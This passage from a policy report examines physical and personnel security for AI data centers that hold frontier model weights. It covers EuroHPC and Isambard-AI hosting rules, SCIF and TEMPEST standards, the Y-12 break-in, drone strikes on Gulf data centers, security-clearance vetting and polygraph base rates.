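Most of this concerns owners and suppliers, as in the Oak Ridge lease terms. The amendment doesn't require staff to hold security clearances or specify what class of attacker a site must withstand. The selection criteria include security as part of "quality of service", one of six technical criteria. The host must report each year on how users used the EU's share of computing time, which would be about a sixth of the machine's total if the EU paid its full 17%. A private training run on the remaining capacity could fall outside that report.

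The call for bids and each site's hosting agreement could still add more detailed rules. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended* scheduled the call for early 2026. The hosting agreement must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU, so it is the obvious place for rules on guards, administrators and outgoing data.

### Isambard-AI and JUPITER

JUPITER, in Germany, is one of Europe's first exascale supercomputers (one exaflop or more). The table compares the documented requirements for JUPITER with those for Isambard-AI. JUPITER's requirements come from the general EuroHPC regulation, and some of Isambard-AI's apply only to the largest awards.

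| Subject | Isambard-AI | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | UK-based researchers and developers from universities, companies and public bodies | For the EU's share, users in a member state or associated country |
| Main permitted uses | AI research in priority scientific fields | Publicly funded research, public sector work and smaller companies' innovation |
| Government priority | UKRI and the ministry can pause other users for urgent national needs | The EU can require direct access for security, defense or emergencies |
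| Checks on users | A link to an eligible organization, a named team and a section on trusted research | Conditions set by the governing board |
| Security of the site | NPSA advice, with legal duties possible under the bill | The host must ensure the machine's security, and the choice of supplier must take account of supply chain security |
| Reporting | Incident reports to a regulator, if the bill applies | Annual audit report and data on the use of computing time |

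The UKRI call and the EuroHPC regulation do not specify how either host screens its administrators, how many people can enter the machine room, or whether anyone may work there alone. They also do not specify how the host would protect other users' data if a security agency took over part of the machine. The University of Bristol's own policies and JUPITER's hosting agreement may cover some of these points. An AI developer would need these details, probably under a non-disclosure agreement, before putting valuable model weights on either machine.

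### Building, user or data

The British bill would require a large commercial data center to manage its risks even if it served only private customers, a case that FISMA does not cover. The bill also counts power, cooling and security systems as part of the data center, which NIST's draft on AI data centers leaves out. But the government's case for the bill is largely about disruption to services, and a regulator could find a site's measures "proportionate" without asking whether they would stop a foreign state from stealing model weights.

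EuroHPC's rules apply mainly to users and, at gigafactories, to owners. Separate national and EU rules cover classified information, so a secret military job on JUPITER would presumably bring stricter requirements, as classified work did for Venado. A civilian training run would not add these requirements. A spy with a genuine post at a European university would pass the location test, and the test does not apply to the host's staff.

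## Securing the ground, the building and its emissions

A contract can require a secure site without specifying how to build one. The most detailed published descriptions of secure buildings come from the American rules for SCIFs, the accredited rooms and buildings used for the most closely held US intelligence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, adapts those rules to AI data centers. It concentrates on construction and other work with long lead times, since a developer can't add thick walls or radio shielding at short notice.

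### Detection, delay and response

A fence or wall only delays an intruder. An alarm helps only if, when it goes off, the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. Delay before the alarm does not help, because the guards have not yet started to respond.

Suppose an intruder needs one minute to cut a data center's fence, one to reach the building, five to break through the wall, and three to find the right rack and pull out its storage drives. These figures are illustrative, but the five minutes for the wall match a forced-entry standard in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). The table shows how much time the guards have, depending on the target and where the first sensor is.

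| Target | First sensor | Time left after the alarm | Guards arrive in 5 minutes | Guards arrive in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage drives | On the fence | 10 minutes | 5 minutes early | 5 minutes late |
| Storage drives | Inside the room | 3 minutes | 2 minutes late | 12 minutes late |
| Outdoor cooling equipment | On the fence | 2 minutes | 3 minutes late | 13 minutes late |

The first two rows have the same wall and guards. In the second row, the intruder is already through the wall when the alarm goes off, so a strong wall and a fast response still fail. The third row is worse for the guards because the wall doesn't protect equipment outside it.

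The American specification puts a SCIF's alarm sensors inside the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves others outside. Earlier warning has to come from "security in depth", meaning outer layers that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the SCIF. Such a layer can be a military base with its own response force, a controlled building, or a fenced compound with a controlled gate.

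How quickly guards must respond depends on these layers and on how staff store the material. In closed storage, staff lock everything in approved safes when the room is empty, and guards have 15 minutes to respond. In open storage, material can stay out, and guards have five minutes, or 15 if the official accepts that the site has security in depth. A working data center is in practice open storage, because its drives stay in racks.

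At a base such as Fort Bliss, the perimeter could therefore justify a slower response and a plainer wall around any SCIF space. This is reasonable if the base detects intruders early. But a fenced compound can qualify without sensors on the fence, and in the example above, a 15-minute response is too slow for every target. Thiergart and colleagues set a five-minute limit for open storage, without the 15-minute exception.

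The rules for Secret information are looser. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a Pentagon checklist, requires either an alarm response within 30 minutes or an inspection every four hours for a room that holds Secret systems outside a safe or vault, provided that a senior official has determined that there is security in depth. Under these rules, guards may not be able to reach a classified hall quickly.

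### How alarms and guards failed at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three protesters broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where NNSA processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium before any guard saw them in person. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, identifies one of them as an 82-year-old nun and reports that a single guard arrived about 20 minutes later.

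The sensors worked, and officers knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent a guard to look. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, which the rules did not allow, and missed the protesters although they were in the picture. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. When the protesters hammered on the wall, officers assumed they were maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first guard to arrive told investigators that he had not noticed the protesters until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

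A senior NNSA official thought that false alarms and the practice of using guards in place of broken equipment may have made the guard force complacent. Managers did not class the cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Staff tested only whether equipment produced a signal, and nobody knew how long one important feature had been broken. During construction, NNSA had also dropped a barrier that would have slowed intruders. Some officials said this was for budget reasons.

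The table above assumes that guards set off as soon as the alarm sounds. At Y-12, the protesters got through all three fences before anyone worked out whether the alarms were real. A working camera might have helped, because it lets an operator confirm an intrusion within seconds, but a faster patrol car would not have made much difference.

Responsibility was also split between two contractors, one running the alarms and cameras and the other supplying the guards. The inspector general found that this seemed to have led to conflicting priorities. A leased site could easily have a similar division, with soldiers at the gate and a company's security staff in the building.

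The protesters never got inside the uranium building. An intruder who reached the outer wall of a data center might not need to get inside to do damage, because transformers and cooling equipment usually stand outdoors. Data centers also have contractors around at odd hours, and large campuses will have construction crews for years. A 2005 inspection found that 16 foreign construction workers had used false documents to enter Y-12 multiple times.

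### Walls, doors and sensors

Intelligence Community Directive 705 requires any work with sensitive compartmented information to take place in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *ICD 705 SCIFs*). A companion standard from the same office, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, covers the building. It defines the perimeter to include the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, since an intruder could otherwise crawl over a false ceiling or under a raised floor. The construction must also show visible evidence of any break-in, which makes it harder for a spy to enter and leave undetected.

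The walls can be ordinary. The basic design in the 2020 specification is three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation. For open storage without security in depth, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood. A concrete vault needs walls at least eight inches thick. Many data centers already have concrete or masonry walls, and inspectors can accept these if they are as strong as the standard designs.

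Openings are harder to secure. The specification calls for as few pipes, cables and ducts through the perimeter as possible and recommends that electricity enter at a single point. Most ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimeters) need steel bars or grilles, and builders must close any gaps around them.

If nobody is watching the entrance, an automated system must check two of the following: a badge, a PIN, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The chance of admitting an unauthorized person must be no more than one in 10,000. That figure presumably does not cover somebody who follows a colleague through the door. The 2020 specification recommends an entry vestibule where practical, but mainly to block the view and muffle sound. Thiergart and colleagues require one at every entrance to the protected area, with interlocking doors and sensors to detect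 a second person. Such a vestibule probably matters more at a site with hundreds of contractors than in a small office where everyone knows each other.

Soundproofing comes in two grades. Under the lower grade, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. The higher grade, for rooms with amplified sound, makes even a radio at full volume faint or inaudible. Both protect against accidental eavesdropping but, according to the specification, are not meant to stop deliberate technical interception. Soundproofing would be useful where researchers discuss training methods, since a rival can benefit from one overheard idea. It seems less important in a noisy machine hall, and the American rules relax the requirements where nobody discusses secrets. Thiergart and colleagues apply the two grades to the whole protected area.

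Inside the perimeter, motion sensors must detect a person who takes four steps, in at least three out of four trials. A switch on each door must trigger before the door opens by more than its own thickness. The alarm needs 24 hours of backup power. If an alarm zone exceeds the limit of one false alarm in 30 days, technicians must find and fix the cause. Such a rule could have helped at Y-12, because guards who hear frequent false alarms stop taking them seriously.

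### TEMPEST and what 100 decibels means

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves as it works and causes small fluctuations on its power lines. Somebody with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct part of what the equipment is processing from these signals. TEMPEST is the set of rules and techniques that prevent this.

Distance is the simplest protection, because signals weaken as they spread. A government TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans for a SCIF and decides whether the controlled land around the facility is enough or the facility needs shielding. ICS 705-1 advises planning any shielding from the start because it costs much more to add later. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published by In Compliance Magazine, explains that ordinary SCIFs often rely on distance, and that meeting ICD 705 does not by itself make a room secure against radio leakage.

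A stricter standard is the National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. It calls for a reduction of 100 decibels at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. Decibels measure a ratio of power on a logarithmic scale:

reduction in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

Every 10 decibels of shielding divides a signal's power by 10, so 100 decibels divides it by 10 billion. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so this has the same effect as moving 100,000 times farther away. A receiver one meter from the shielded equipment would pick up about as much as it would from unshielded equipment 100 kilometers away.

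This requires a metal enclosure on all six sides, with special doors, filters on the power lines, and treatment for every pipe and cable that passes through. Adding a few of these parts to a normal SCIF is not enough. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, notes that the usual design would need substantial changes.

Shielding also works less well at low frequencies. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's datasheet, lists 100 decibels of magnetic-field attenuation at 100 kilohertz but 20 at one kilohertz, where it cuts the power only by a factor of 100. Changes in a cluster's electricity use could also reveal information to anyone monitoring the power lines. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require dedicated power conditioning as well as shielding.

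Engineers traditionally label equipment and cables that carry unencrypted secrets "red" and those that carry only encrypted or unclassified signals "black". They keep the two apart so that red signals don't leak onto a black cable and leave the building. Thiergart and colleagues apply the labels to whole areas. A red zone may hold protected models and secrets, and any system with network access to them must be inside one. A black zone can be in the same building but has no network path to the protected models and secrets. Red zones need radio shielding, and nobody may use wireless devices in them.

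The draft also calls for systems that process protected weights to be housed in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. Shielding the hall does not stop a receiver hidden inside it, for example in a cooling controller, from picking up emissions, but a shielded rack would reduce what that receiver could pick up. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full specification or a reduced one.

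The case for heavy shielding is strongest around equipment that holds encryption keys or classified inputs, because both can be short enough that a spy might collect them from stray radio signals. A key may be only 256 bits long and could unlock a stolen drive full of weights. It is hard to see how a spy could collect the weights themselves this way, since they run to terabytes. Commercial sites may have little such shielding today. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against emissions outside classified environments.

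### Protected cables between buildings

A cable that leaves the shielded area needs its own protection. A protected distribution system is a conduit that makes it hard to tap a cable unnoticed. The Committee on National Security Systems' *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015) describes using these systems to carry unencrypted classified data through less secure areas, and emphasizes detecting an attack more than preventing it.

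One common type of protected distribution system is a steel pipe with permanently sealed joints. It normally runs at least an inch away from walls and ceilings so that inspectors can see all of it. Markings help them follow it, but no label may reveal that it carries classified data. If the pipe is hidden above a ceiling or under a floor, it needs an alarm. In that case, STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026) calls for testing the alarm at least once a week instead of inspecting the pipe visually every day. DCSA's *Protected Distribution System Checklist* (2016), from the agency that oversees security at defense contractors, calls for guards to respond within 15 minutes.

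The committee prefers encryption where possible and does not allow these conduits in areas without access controls. Thiergart and colleagues want both encryption and a conduit for traffic from the systems that hold weights, so even an encrypted cable to the next building would need a conduit. The conduit gives the developer a second layer of protection if the encryption has a flaw, and inspectors might also notice sabotage. This only works within a campus, because a link between cities crosses land that the operator doesn't control and has to rely on encryption.

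### Who accredits the building

At an American SCIF, the site security manager oversees construction and reports problems, while a separate accrediting official approves the design, arranges an inspection and can later suspend the accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues let either a company's chief security officer or its site security manager act as the accrediting authority. One person could then supervise the work and approve it, while employed by a company that loses money each week the building stands idle. Their draft lists as an open question whether this offers meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

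Experience at Y-12 suggests that contractors' assessments of their own security offer little assurance. Before the break-in, NNSA rated the site's security highly, and senior officials considered it one of the better performers. Those ratings came from quarterly reports that relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Federal officials knew about the repair backlog but told investigators that they could no longer intervene under the contractor oversight system then in place. After the break-in, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector had found a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it.

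Government ownership does not guarantee security either, as the government-owned Y-12 site showed. Outsiders need to test the defenses without warning the people who run them. The SCIF rules already require one outside check on contractors, who must hold a current certificate for their alarm systems under a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organization. The draft SL5 standard adopts the SCIF rules on alarms, so this check might also apply under SL5.

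Another option at dual-use sites is to write the lease so that the government officials who will already be accrediting the classified part of the campus also inspect the commercial halls. A developer may dislike giving them that access, but using them would be cheaper than creating a new inspection body.

### Applying room rules to data halls

The SCIF rules mostly suit offices and modest computer rooms, and parts of them fit a large data center badly. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If water carried away the heat from one gigawatt, the planned size of the Savannah River data center, and warmed by 10°C, pumps would have to move about 24 metric tons of water every second. Even if a campus splits this flow among several buildings, the pipes need many large openings in perimeters that are supposed to have few. Metal pipes can also conduct signals out of a shielded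 space, so TEMPEST specialists may ask for grounding or a non-conducting section.

Following the SCIF advice to bring in electricity at one point makes signal leaks easier to control, since there is only one place to filter and inspect, but it also gives a saboteur a single target. Data center operators usually want several separate supplies, so a site would have to either give up some reliability or filter each supply separately.

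Staff arm a SCIF's alarm when the last person leaves, but a data hall with technicians on every shift may never be empty, so its alarm may never be armed. The specification allows some sensors to stay armed while others are off, so an operator could make each block of racks its own alarm zone and disarm it only for repairs.

Repairs would be frequent in a hall with tens of thousands of chips. Each repair may require opening a shielded rack, and a worn or badly closed door lets signals out. Thiergart and colleagues also require two authorized people present at all times, and an escort for anyone without the highest internal clearance. Staffing therefore accounts for much of the cost of the physical rules, and that cost grows with the number of racks they cover.

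One answer is to cover fewer racks, but the draft does not specify whether to separate the systems that hold weights by rack, by room or by building, or how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several red zones share. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that ICD 705 may need an update and extra rules for AI data centers. For now, they let the developer apply a subset of the existing rules, depending on whether it mainly fears theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of methods.

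### Sabotage of power and cooling

SCIF rules mainly protect secrecy. Documents in a SCIF can stay safe when the power fails, but a training run stops. The Foundation for American Innovation considers it more important to protect physical equipment and the computers that control it when the attacker is a capable state. NIST's draft on AI data centers covers neither the building nor these control systems. The SCIF specification calls for the operator to record which building systems have outside connections, such as those for remote monitoring, and how it protects them, so an inspector at least knows where to look.

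The work lost in a power cut depends on when developers last saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. They can restart from that copy once the site is repaired, so they lose only the work done since then and the time the repair takes. A tripped breaker might delay the run by hours, while a destroyed high-voltage transformer could delay it by months if the site has no spare.

The developer also has to protect the checkpoints. Keeping a copy at another site guards against fire and flooding, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The second site would need the same protection against theft as the first.

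Loss of cooling is less likely to destroy the chips, because they normally slow down or shut off when they overheat. A patient saboteur might prefer small faults that look like ordinary breakdowns, such as a pump that keeps failing. Temperature sensors independent of the main control system would help operators check its readings.

Outdoor equipment is the weakest point, as the third row of the table shows. A site could protect it by putting sensors farther out, building walls around transformers and chillers, or keeping guards close by. Walls also help protect against rifle fire from outside the fence.

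### Drones and the strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Amazon first said "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates. The next day, it confirmed on its service dashboard that drones had directly hit two facilities in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (quoted in w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a prolonged recovery.

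*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from fire suppression caused further damage. Chan notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at such sites are meant to keep out intruders, not to stop missiles. Later in March, Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks but did not specify the location or any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Reuters called the earlier Emirates strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

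A drone crosses a fence in seconds, leaving guards almost no time to respond. A site can try to shoot drones down or jam them, strengthen its roofs, and spread out its transformers and generators so one hit does not disable them all. It can do little to hide. A military base may have better air defenses than a business park, but a site's military work may also be the reason it is attacked. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

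Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and Chan describes the disruption as localized and limited. A frontier training run probably could not move as easily, because it needs a whole cluster of closely connected chips and few developers have a second one idle. Thiergart and colleagues would also confine each group of systems with direct access to weights to one physical facility, which makes theft harder but leaves the run more exposed to a single strike.

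Smaller drones could threaten a site even far from a war. Someone could launch one from a truck outside the fence to damage a transformer or carry a radio receiver close to the building. Controlled land around a site keeps people away but protects less against a receiver that can fly over it. This strengthens the case for shielding the racks that handle encryption keys.

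## Clearances and vetting

Fences and alarms keep strangers out, but a data center has to let in technicians, system administrators and guards. Vetting is how an organization decides which of them to trust. The most thorough form in common use is the background investigation for a US government security clearance.

### From job offer to unescorted access

If a contractor wants to hire a technician to replace failed processors in the classified hall of a shared data center, the technician cannot apply for a clearance alone. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor them, and the job has to require access to classified information, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants.

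The agency also designates the position by rating how much damage someone in that job could do. According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, the designation determines the tier of the investigation, and the tier determines what data investigators collect. If officials class the job as routine maintenance and overlook that the technician will handle drives containing model weights, the investigation will probably be too shallow.

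The technician then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Knowingly lying on it is a federal crime. The technician also gives fingerprints. The agency runs initial checks on identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases.

Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, which they can withdraw at any time. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that, across government, about 80% of workers undergoing vetting do not have to wait for the final decision to start work, though only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. An interim clearance could let the technician work among the racks for months before an investigator interviews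 any references.

During the full investigation, an investigator checks the form against records and, for more sensitive jobs, interviews the technician and people who know them. A government adjudicator then weighs the results against the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, in effect since June 2017, which cover concerns such as foreign influence and money problems. Some agencies also require a polygraph, medical exam, or psychological exam. Agencies differ in the risks they accept, so at a site with several government users, one agency may reject a technician whom another accepts.

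A favorable decision makes the technician eligible, but the agency must still grant the clearance and confirm a need-to-know before the technician can enter the hall without an escort.

Vetting continues for as long as the technician holds the job. The government used to reinvestigate people every five to ten years, but it now enrolls them in continuous vetting, an automated system that regularly searches records on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and other subjects. Cleared staff must also report certain changes in their lives and worrying behavior by colleagues, and they update the questionnaire every five years. These measures can reveal an arrest or a large unexplained payment much sooner than a periodic reinvestigation would. But a private conversation with a foreign intelligence officer probably won't appear in any database.

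### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of federal background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting and news site, reports the agency's latest averages for contractors' staff, in days:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

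Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Earlier figures were lower partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. With those cases excluded, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret. All these numbers deserve some caution, because *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruiter's guide, cites a December 2025 Government Accountability Office finding that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

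DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council. One cause is continuous vetting, because investigators must follow up on its serious alerts. The backlog of these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in that quarter. Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project, and that nobody can tell them when the alert will be resolved.

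An eight-month wait for a clearance is longer than many frontier training runs, so a developer that needs cleared technicians must start vetting them well before the run or hire people who already hold clearances. DCSA takes about two days to move an already vetted person from one Pentagon organization to another. This gives an established laboratory an advantage over a new campus, which has to compete for the same limited pool of cleared people.

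### Q, L and the Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy issues its own clearances, called Q and L. Federal guidelines on temporary access, which the department publishes, pair L with Confidential and Secret, and Q with Top Secret. For nuclear weapons information classified as Restricted Data, however, an L clearance covers only the Confidential level, so anyone who needs Secret Restricted Data must have a Q. A technician with unescorted access to El Capitan would therefore presumably need a Q, even if the machine held nothing Top Secret.

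People who work with nuclear explosives or have access to large quantities of weapons-usable nuclear material need more than a Q clearance. They must also take part in the Human Reliability Program. Each year, a supervisor reviews their conduct, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and security officials review their file. Participants also take random drug and alcohol tests. Managers can take a participant off the job immediately if a concern arises.

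Continuous vetting mostly searches records, whereas this program requires people who know the employee to assess how the employee is coping. That might catch a problem, such as a family crisis or a threat from abroad, before it appears in a record. The program is also intrusive and expensive, so it would suit the few people who control a model's weights better than the whole staff of a data center. Its regulations, part 712 of Title 10, let the department add other jobs that could significantly affect national security, which in principle could include administering a laboratory machine that trains a frontier model.

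### Users of unclassified supercomputers

Users of the department's open-science machines, such as those at Oak Ridge and Argonne, do not need a clearance. They typically join an approved project, prove their identity, agree to rules of use and log in with two separate credentials. Foreign nationals usually also provide passport and immigration details. Department Order 142.3B requires a review before they get access to a laboratory or its non-public information and technology. The order can also apply to remote users.

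The rules are stricter at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The defense authorization act for 2025 barred citizens of China and Russia, among other countries, from their non-public areas unless the department grants a waiver. The ban covers physical entry, and the department's own review would determine whether such a person could use an unclassified machine like Tuolumne remotely.

These checks would be a weak basis for trusting someone with a company's unreleased model, which may be far more valuable than anything else on the machine.

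### The SL5 draft's private clearances

A private developer cannot sponsor its staff for clearances unless they need classified information for government work. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private substitute, the Sensitivity Levels Framework. Under this framework, a company assigns every position one of five levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights, and reviews the assignments annually.

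Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's, which the company checks against sources it can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, it also interviews the employee and their references. The obligations increase with the level:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2: a standard non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring
- SenL-3: reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs
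- SenL-4: giving notice of travel, and accepting that some actions need a second person's approval
- SenL-5: special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises a concern. Government employees update the questionnaire only every five years. But the automated checks between updates use government records that the company can't see, so the shorter interval doesn't make the company's system stricter overall. If a foreign service recruits an employee just after a screening, that person could also work for a year before the next one, unless monitoring detects a problem.

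Even a technician who only changes cooling parts would need SenL-5, the level meant for weight custodians, to work in a red zone without an escort. The draft shares a weakness with interim clearances because it allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, before vetting is complete.

### What a company cannot see or do

Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but accept that private vetting is "inherently limited". The largest gap is in information. A company can confirm a degree or find a bankruptcy, but it cannot ask whether an intelligence agency has seen the applicant meeting a foreign officer. An applicant who lies on the company's form could lose the job, but would not ordinarily be committing a federal crime, as they would be by lying on the SF-86.

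State law can make counterintelligence checks harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law on investigative consumer reports. Under that law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible in California and in Illinois, which restricts the use of biometric data.

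The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. Federal law also limits hiring discrimination by citizenship or national origin, with exceptions where another law or a government contract requires it. A developer that refused to hire any foreigners could therefore break the law.

The government could run the sensitive checks itself. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* told several agencies to partner with willing AI companies within 120 days, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as a possible form of help. A Just Security article suggests that the government could keep the intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would fill the main gap in private vetting, but the employee might have no way to challenge a mistake. The article also suggests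 that Congress override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs.

Companies are recruiting people who know how foreign intelligence services work. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). Former officers bring expertise, but they can't give companies access to their old agency's databases.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

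Even a government with full access to records has trouble finding spies, because there are so few of them. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a National Research Council committee, shows why with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of whom are spies. Everyone takes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time, not that 90% of results are correct. The committee considered this more accurate than a real polygraph would be.

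Examiners have to decide how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The committee calculated the results for two thresholds:

| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, the test detects 80% of them and wrongly fails about 16% of loyal employees. The chance that somebody who fails is a spy is:

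(10 × 0.80) ÷ (10 × 0.80 + 9,990 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

At one threshold, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. The other threshold raises this to about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies then pass. A pass at that threshold also means very little, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245.

The many false alarms are due more to the number of loyal people tested than to the quality of the test. To catch eight spies with only eight false alarms, the test would need a false-alarm rate 200 times lower than the one in the example.

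Polygraph screening is probably less accurate in practice than in studies. Nearly all the research involved specific incidents such as mock crimes, which are easier to ask about than a whole career, and a trained spy may know how to alter their responses. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. It thought testing might still deter some people and prompt others to confess, but warned that too much faith in the results could lead agencies to relax other protections. The Department of Energy later cut the number of employees subject to testing from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

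The same arithmetic applies to any screening for rare offenders, including software that flags unusual behavior. At a data center with 500 staff, a test with the more sensitive threshold would flag about 80 people even if none of them was a spy. Repeated checks make this worse. DCSA has about 984,000 contractor enrollments in continuous vetting, so a false-alarm rate of just one in 1,000 per day would produce almost 1,000 false alarms daily. (That rate is only an illustration.)

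A flag should therefore lead to a closer look before any dismissal. The National Research Council noted that agencies might otherwise stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees. Medicine often handles the same problem with a more accurate follow-up test, but the committee found none for the polygraph. Adding a different kind of screening could still help. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the polygraph's, it would cut the 1,598 false alarms to about 256 while still catching six or seven of the ten spies. The committee saw good theoretical reasons for combining methods but found no serious studies of doing so. A spy trained to beat one test may also have trained for the other.

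Screening achieves little unless investigators have enough time to follow up the flags they receive. A site should assume that some spies will pass the screening. Limits on what any one employee can do are effective even when nobody knows whom to suspect.

### The dispute over foreign-born researchers

Screening by nationality would affect a very large share of AI researchers. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites figures from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, showing that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China. A rule against non-citizens would exclude fewer than 70%, since many of these people have become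 citizens and some are Americans who studied abroad. The loss would still be severe for most developers, and some of those excluded would presumably go to work for rivals, including in China.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

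An arrest in October strengthened the case for restrictions. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that an engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorized to use. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he was also in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

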